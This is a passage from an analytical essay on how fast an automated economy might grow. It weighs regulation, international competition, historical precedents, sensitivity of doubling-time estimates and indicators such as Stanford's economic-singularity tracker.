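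Limits on land use, water use or pollution could have the same effect, unless firms found ways to use less land and water or pollute less. An economy that switched to solar power, for example, could keep growing under a limit on carbon emissions.

Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a law against using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. Reserving jobs in this way would slow GDP growth more than it would slow growth in physical production.

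Requiring people to supervise factory robots would limit production directly, though perhaps not for many years. If every 100 robots needed one supervisor, the American labour force of 165 million could supervise 16.5 billion robots. Starting from a million robots, the country would reach that limit after 14 doublings. Even if every robot needed its own supervisor, the country could double its robots about seven times before running out of people.

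A ban stops growth from automation in the country that imposes it, but other countries can keep automating. How much the ban slows world growth depends on the size of the economies that still allow automation. The next table shows how long those economies would take to match the combined output of the rest of the world, if the rest grew at 3% a year.

| Starting share of world output | Doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 2.2 years |
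|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.4 years | 16 years |
| 5% | 5.4 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |

If only countries with 1% of world output allowed automation, and their economies doubled every 2.2 years, the world economy would be growing at only about 4% a year after five years. The table also optimistically assumes that small countries can grow at full speed from the first day and get every part they need. A ban that covered most of the world could therefore delay explosive growth by a decade or more, even if it eventually failed.

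### Would competition defeat restraint?

Binder expects regulation to slow automation but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, firms could build them in another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. Any country that allowed it would become much richer within a few years, so countries would always be tempted to allow it.

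Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument about AI itself. They expect the prospect of vast wealth and military power to weaken any agreement between governments, and they expect restrictions to become harder to enforce. Governments could probably control the largest training runs for some time, because these need so much computing hardware. But studies of image-recognition software found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 9 to 16 months. At that pace it would fall tenfold every two and a half to four and a half years, and governments would have to watch more and more people.

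In an interview with Patel, Erdil agreed that a single permissive jurisdiction would be enough for explosive growth to begin. He expects differences in growth to follow the borders between regulatory systems, much as Britain and the Netherlands industrialised before the rest of Europe. (He and Besiroglu had by then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.)

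The argument about surveillance is stronger for software than for factories. A small group might train an AI in secret, but an economy that doubled every year would need mines, power stations and factories too large to hide. Other governments could see the expansion and try to cut off its supplies.

Chips would be an obvious target for regulation. Binder says an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", but making advanced chips still requires ASML's machines. A small country without access to those chips would have to use worse ones or develop its own chip industry, which could take many years.

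Patel asked what would happen if the United States embargoed a country such as the United Arab Emirates for growing too fast. Besiroglu thought such an embargo plausible once the power of AI was clear, though he said other countries would also want to copy the policies behind the growth. Erdil thought a few large countries with enough land could still grow without outside suppliers, but from a lower base. He thought the United States could grow explosively even if nobody else adopted AI.

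The competition argument is therefore convincing for the United States and China, but much weaker for small countries. An agreement between the two largest economies, backed by control over chips, might hold for years. Governments can act quickly. According to Binder, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an AI model with strong hacking abilities, days after its release. But a short restriction on one model is weak evidence about whether governments would give up enormous growth for decades.

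How far competition undermines restraint also depends on what a country loses by waiting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that, if growth keeps accelerating, a leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. But it finds one objection fairly convincing: lagging countries could copy technology the leader had worked hard to develop. The leader would probably need a determined effort to prevent this, such as a wider version of today's export controls on AI chips. If copying remained easy, a country could regulate strictly for a few years and later adopt methods others had tested, though it would still have to build the factories.

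The pace governments choose may also depend on whether a larger economy would bring military dominance. Erdil doubts that a one-year lead would be enough for a country to risk war, because even Russia's 1970s missiles might deter a much more advanced opponent. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological progress, enough for dominance. If Erdil is right, governments could safely move more slowly. But leaders would have to trust that old weapons would still protect them, and many might prefer not to slow down.

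### What past restrictions show

Nuclear power is a good test because many countries held back a valuable technology despite competition between states and without a treaty requiring them to. Public fear of accidents and pollution slowed construction or led to closures in North America after the Three Mile Island accident, and in Japan after the Fukushima meltdowns. Germany, which has an unusually strong green movement, closed its reactors.

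Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power, because AI would bring far more wealth and could give a country an overwhelming military advantage. The objection is reasonable, because a country that closes its reactors can burn coal or gas, or build wind farms, and its economy may barely suffer, while a country that refused to automate might have no other way to keep up with a rival whose economy doubles every two years.

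But nuclear weapons are also a partial success for restraint. Arms control hasn't stopped them from spreading, as Erdil and Besiroglu say, yet only nine countries have them, and many more could probably have built them. If restraint worked about as well for automation, explosive growth could still begin, because one large country is enough, but most of the world could keep growing slowly for a long time.

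Their other precedent is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to stop other countries from acquiring a profitable technology. It is weaker evidence about countries that agree not to use one, since England was protecting its own lead and its rivals all wanted to industrialise.

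The faster an economy could grow, the more a temporary ban would slow it, and the more tempting the ban would be to break. If a ban held for ten years before smuggling defeated it, an economy that obeyed it would miss a rise of about a third if it could have grown 3% a year, and a thousandfold rise if it could have doubled every year.

None of these cases involves a technology that could multiply output many times over. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that history offers few such examples, so they base their judgment of "unlikely" more on incentives than on past restrictions that failed. They also accept that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into supporting strict rules. The history of nuclear power suggests this could happen.

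### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

If restrictions differ between countries, those with the fewest may gain the most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian states could expand their industry faster because they can make people save more and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. Power could then shift away from democracies, "perhaps decisively". In a podcast conversation, Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power.

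Modest differences in how much countries reinvest could add up quickly. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at 0.59 a year if it reinvested everything. If one reinvests half its output after replacing worn-out equipment and the other reinvests 70%, the second will produce more than three times as much as the first after ten years. Waiting for permission could matter even more. In the table of waits, an economy that doubles in 12 months would be about nine times as large after a decade as one with the same equipment and a one-year wait.

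History offers some support. *Regimes and industrialization* compares most of the world's countries over 200 years and finds that autocracies may have a significant advantage in building industry. It argues that autocratic leaders are more likely than democratic leaders to favour heavy industry because they depend on different social groups for support, face different security threats and have different policy tools. Economies focused on heavy industry grow fastest in Binder's model. But favouring heavy industry doesn't necessarily make the whole economy grow faster, and the autocracies in the data depended on human workers.

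Persuasion's *Are Democracies Worse at Climate Adaptation* gives a more direct reason to expect faster building outside liberal democracies, which require large projects to meet complex rules on environmental impact, safety, labour and public consultation. China built medical facilities for Covid patients within days. Tesla's 168-day car factory is also in China, so Binder's building times may be harder to match in a democracy, even with the same robots.

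*Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* argues that democracies handle climate problems better than authoritarian governments do, because they are more flexible and accountable and let information flow more freely. These strengths could matter in an automated economy, where a government that hid bad news might keep building the wrong factories. But they would do less to speed up construction of a standard design that already worked.

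The advantage also depends on policy, which democracies could change. They could approve standard factory designs once, set aside land in advance, or exempt certain regions from normal procedures. Fear of falling behind would push them to do so. A democracy might therefore build almost as fast as its rival if it saw automation as a military contest rather than mainly as a threat to jobs.

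## Which disagreements could evidence narrow?

Some assumptions affect the doubling time much more than others. The table changes one assumption at a time, using the rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Assumption | Faster case | Slower case | Doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | Every machine runs all week | Today's working hours | 0.55 to 1.2 years | 2.3 |
| Saving | Everything reinvested | A little over half reinvested | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 1.8 |
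| Energy | Fossil fuels | Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.88 to 1.5 years | 1.8 |
| Robots and computing | Central cost | Ten times the cost | 0.88 to 1.5 years | 1.7 |
| Building delays | None | Average of two years for buildings, six months for equipment | 0.88 to 1.5 years | 1.7 |
| Metal ores | Today's ores | Poorer ores after a few doublings | 0.88 to 0.90 years | 1.03 |

None of these changes moves the estimated doubling time from a year to weeks or decades. The combinations Binder published in this study give estimates from six months, assuming free labour and machines that never stop, to three years, assuming today's working hours, building delays, costlier mining and ordinary saving.

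He hasn't published a case that also includes tenfold robot costs, solar power with batteries and the longest delays. By a rough combination of his figures, such an economy would double in four or five years, or in nine or ten if it reinvested half its output. Doubling in weeks would need new technology. Doubling would take several decades, as it does today, only if automation remained incomplete or people held growth back, by law or by consuming nearly everything the economy produced.

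Researchers could measure some of the disputed quantities now, including how long factories take to build and how long robots last. Others, such as how many tasks will still need people, will become clear only as automation spreads. Nobody can settle in advance what future technology will allow or what governments will choose.

### What could researchers measure now?

Building times are the easiest to check. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 months if cost is no constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. American firms can refit an existing factory much faster. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville to make electric vehicles. Since refitting includes installing a new production line, the gap between China and the West probably comes more from land, permits and construction than from machinery.

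The answer also depends on when a factory is considered finished. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, but its first trial cars came eight months after work began. Agility, an American firm, plans to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year at its RoboFab factory but currently makes 150 to 500. Weak demand may explain much of that shortfall, but RoboFab would still be listed as finished in a record of construction times. A better record would cover the time from the first spending on each factory until it reached its planned output.

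These differences matter little for a doubling time of about a year, but more for shorter ones. An economy that could double in six months with a three-month average delay would take about ten months with a one-year delay. If two-year projects remain normal even for firms with unlimited money, the estimates of four to eight months are probably too short. If a firm built a whole steelworks in a few weeks, a doubling time of weeks would be much easier to believe.

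Working hours affect the result most, and the data on them are weak outside manufacturing. For mining, Binder uses 46 hours a week, which is how long the average miner works. But a mine with two crews could already run for 92 hours, so running it nonstop would raise output by a factor of 1.8, not the 3.7 implied by a 46-hour week. Many trucks and excavators record their own running hours, so better figures may already exist. If mines and building sites run for much longer each week than their average employee works, an automated economy would gain less from continuous operation, and the nine-month end of Binder's final range would look too fast.

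For robots, the most useful measure combines price and working life. A $300,000 robot that wears out after a year of nonstop work costs $34 an hour, more than the $30 wage Binder uses. A $30,000 robot that lasts five years costs less than a dollar an hour. Neither figure includes repairs, electricity or computing. Warehouses that use large numbers of robots could provide data on price and working life within a few years, long before robots can do every job.

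Binder thinks robots could plausibly be mass-produced for less than $100,000 each. If they cost $100,000 and computing cost about three times what he assumes, interpolating between his cases gives a doubling time of a little over a year. Four-legged robots are an encouraging precedent. Epoch AI reports that Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with basic models at about $1,600, though these may do much less than Boston Dynamics' robots.

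Input-output data from China, India or Vietnam would test whether older, more labour-intensive methods could multiply faster once labour was free, as Binder's historical tables suggest. If so, tables for countries that still use many workers and little machinery should give higher growth rates than the average of 0.54 a year from the coarse tables for rich countries. A result of 0.8 or more in several such countries would support doubling in four to eight months. Results near 0.54 would suggest that the high rates for 1947 come more from old statistics than from old methods.

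The calculation would need reliable figures for the value of each industry's equipment. Rich countries' rates already vary enough that a small difference in one country would mean little.

### What will become clear as automation spreads?

The economy could grow quickly even with slow robots. If robots worked at half a person's pace, firms would need twice as many of them and twice as much computing. By the same interpolation, this would lengthen a ten-and-a-half-month doubling time by less than a month. A robot that works quickly but needs a person nearby to deal with problems could slow growth much more, because the supply of workers would again limit growth. Trials should therefore report how often people step in, including remotely, as well as how much work the robots finish.

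Economists could use similar records to measure how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti's projection starts with machines taking over about 1.7% of those tasks each year. At 20% a year, machines would take over half of them in about three years. A sustained rate near 20% in mining, metals, machinery and power would be strong evidence against the slow projection, even if schools and hospitals changed very little.

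Lists of the tasks that AI can do can be misleading. The economist Phil Trammell gave Epoch AI an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it in a video call. An AI could have written the email, but she would have had to study it before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. An AI that could do half of her tasks would have saved her no time until it could do the other half too. Automation may therefore affect output later and more suddenly than task-based forecasts predict, so the lack of a large effect so far is only weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

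The existing data are also poor. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, called for "a Manhattan Project for data". He said the main American database of job tasks is low-quality and rarely updated, and that economists don't know how demand for most things responds to price.

Imas also wants to measure how much people will pay to keep a human involved. In an experiment with real money, buyers valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, they valued the human-made print much less but the AI-made print the same. So people may keep paying for human work where it feels personal, which would hold back GDP more than factory output.

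The current AI boom is a partial test of how quickly chip supply can grow. Patel says Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago because better AI models have made computing more valuable. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to expand. If advanced chip capacity still grows by less than 20% a year once capable robots are helping to build factories, the Samsung engineer's forecast will look right. Growth of 40% a year would be enough for an economy that doubled every year if the computing needed per worker also fell by 30% a year.

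Gearbox production could provide an earlier test of robot forecasts. Epoch AI expects production of precision reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, to at least double by 2028 under current expansion plans. If manufacturers fell well short of that while buyers were waiting for robots, forecasts of millions of humanoids a year by 2030 would need to be lowered.

### Stanford's measure of a self-reproducing loop

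The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rates 12 indicators from across the American economy each month to look for signs of very fast, automation-driven growth. It builds on a 2021 paper by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs of such growth and concluded that it wasn't near.

The most relevant indicator is the network-adjusted private capital share, which is the part of each dollar spent on a good that goes to the owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. The rest goes mainly to workers.

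Suppose a machine builder pays 30 cents of each dollar of sales to its owners, 20 cents to its workers and 50 cents for steel. The steelworks pays 40 cents of each dollar to its owners and 60 cents to its workers. The network-adjusted share for machinery is

0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50

If the machine builder replaces all its workers and prices stay the same, its owners receive 50 cents and the share rises to 70%. It can't reach 100% until the steelworks replaces its workers too. For all industries at once, the calculation is

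s = k + sA

Here s is the list of network-adjusted shares, k is what each industry pays its own owners per dollar of sales, and A is the input-output table that Binder uses.

When a good's share reaches 100%, nobody in the supply chain earns a wage for making it. Trammell, who helped build the tracker, told Epoch AI that production of such a good could continue even if everyone on Earth died. For an economy to reproduce itself, the shares would have to approach 100% for a whole group of goods that supply one another, including steel, machinery, electricity, chips and robots.

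They are far from that. Trammell told Patel that the share for American computers and electronics has been stable at around 50%. Stanford's July 2026 update lists it as flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and is below its peak from earlier this century. Stanford rates both as neutral evidence.

The capital share can rise without any automation. Suppose owners receive half of a chip's $100 price, and a shortage pushes the price to $150. If owners keep the extra $50, their share rises to 67% although no worker has lost a job. The capital share can also stay low while machines do nearly all the work, because wages may rise sharply for the few people who still do a task that nothing can replace.

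Standard input-output tables treat a new machine as an investment, not as an input to the goods it makes. Unless Stanford adjusts for this, a factory without workers could score close to 100% even if people built all its machines by hand. Stanford plans to describe the method further in a working paper.

Counting hours of human work instead of wages would avoid most of these problems. The same type of calculation could show how many hours go into a machine tool, including those spent making the equipment that produced it. If that number fell towards zero, the estimates of about a year would look much more plausible, but if it fell by nine-tenths and then stopped, weak links would be the better explanation.

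Such data would also have to be published more often. Trammell says the detailed figures for semiconductors appear only every five years, in which time an economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold. He also suggests looking at countries such as Japan, where some industries are more automated. A French economist in the 1700s could have anticipated industrialisation better by watching other countries.

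### The other indicators

Stanford gives no indicator its lowest rating, contradictory evidence. The table shows the July 2026 ratings and one way in which each could mislead.

| Indicator | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Official statistics miss some income from AI chips |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | The same missing income lowers it |
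| Growth in output per hour of work | Neutral | Gains may come late, once AI can do whole jobs |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Heavy government borrowing can also raise it |
| Capital's share of all income | Strong | It was rising long before recent AI |
| Network-adjusted share, electronics | Neutral | Shortages can raise profits |
| Highest network-adjusted share | Neutral | One unusual industry can set the figure |
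| Computers and similar equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | The share was just as high in the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Firms may be buying software for their staff |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | It continues an old trend |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Electric motors can replace engines that use more energy |
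| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Electric cars and data centres add demand without automating factories |

To set the ratings, Stanford fits a trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates what would have followed if the trend had stayed flat at its 2010 level. If the latest one-year average is higher than 80% of the simulations, Stanford calls it mild evidence, and if it is higher than 95%, strong evidence.

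Even if nothing had changed, one in five indicators, or two or three of the 12, would reach at least the mild level by chance. Six have reached it, but several of them measure similar things. An indicator can also score highly by continuing to rise at its old pace, because Stanford deliberately counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. Both "strong" ratings arose this way, so they provide little evidence about whether AI has changed anything. Stanford sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

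Capital's share of income is, on its own, weak evidence of how far AI has automated the economy. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, finds that labour's share of income in American business fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, mostly before today's AI systems existed. Imas told Patel that some economists attribute the apparent fall to changes in accounting. Even full automation of factories might not raise capital's share across the whole economy, because if people soon had all the goods they wanted, they might spend most of their money on human services. A falling labour share together with much faster growth would be better evidence. Trammell and Korinek expect both if machines can do all production. So far, growth has stayed near its historical average.

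Epoch AI, in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach two points by 2028. An error that large would matter when choosing between forecasts of 2% and 4% growth, but it couldn't hide an economy that was doubling every year. Trammell points out that measured GDP could grow slowly for a while even after full automation, if people kept shifting their spending to new products that were still hard to make. Counts of steel tonnage, machine tools and kilowatt-hours would then be better guides than GDP.

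Interest rates provide evidence about years further ahead because they depend on what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Rates also rise when capital becomes more productive. Under the savings rule used earlier, with η at 1.5, five years of 2% growth followed by five years of 30% growth would require a ten-year real interest rate of at least 24%. Actual rates are far below that, so investors are not expecting explosive growth within the next few years.

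Investors may still think very fast growth is possible. Suppose they saw a 10% chance that everyone, including bondholders, would be enormously rich in ten years. A ten-year bond's payout would then be almost worthless to them in that scenario, so they would pay at most a tenth less for the bond today. That would raise its yield by only about one percentage point, and government borrowing could easily do the same. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now rates interest rates as mild evidence, after rating them neutral in an earlier version of its tracker, but a rise this small can't show whether investors expect a chance of fast growth or are responding to government borrowing.

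Trammell compares this kind of tracking to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. If AI first transforms software and reaches factories later, most indicators will move only once the change is under way. The network-adjusted share for chips could give an earlier warning, because automated chip production might come before wider automation.

### What can't evidence settle in advance?

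The estimates of days or weeks depend on technology that doesn't exist. Engineers could still test parts of it, for example by checking whether Binder's very thin solar panels last a year outdoors. They could also build a small version of his whole solar power system and measure how quickly it returned the energy used to make it. A payback time of a few weeks would support his 16-day estimate for energy, but not for chips or robots. A failed test would count against one design but leave open whether another could work. Evidence can therefore gradually make these estimates more believable, but is unlikely to rule them out.

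Disagreements about political choices are even harder to narrow with evidence. In his interview with Forethought, Binder argued that the economy could still double roughly every year under heavy regulation. Researchers can check part of this by measuring how long projects wait for permits and how much faster similar projects go ahead elsewhere. His argument that competition would defeat restraint is harder to test in advance. Exemptions for robot factories or new limits on chip exports would give some indication of what governments intend, but a serious accident, an election or a rival's sudden lead could change those intentions within months.
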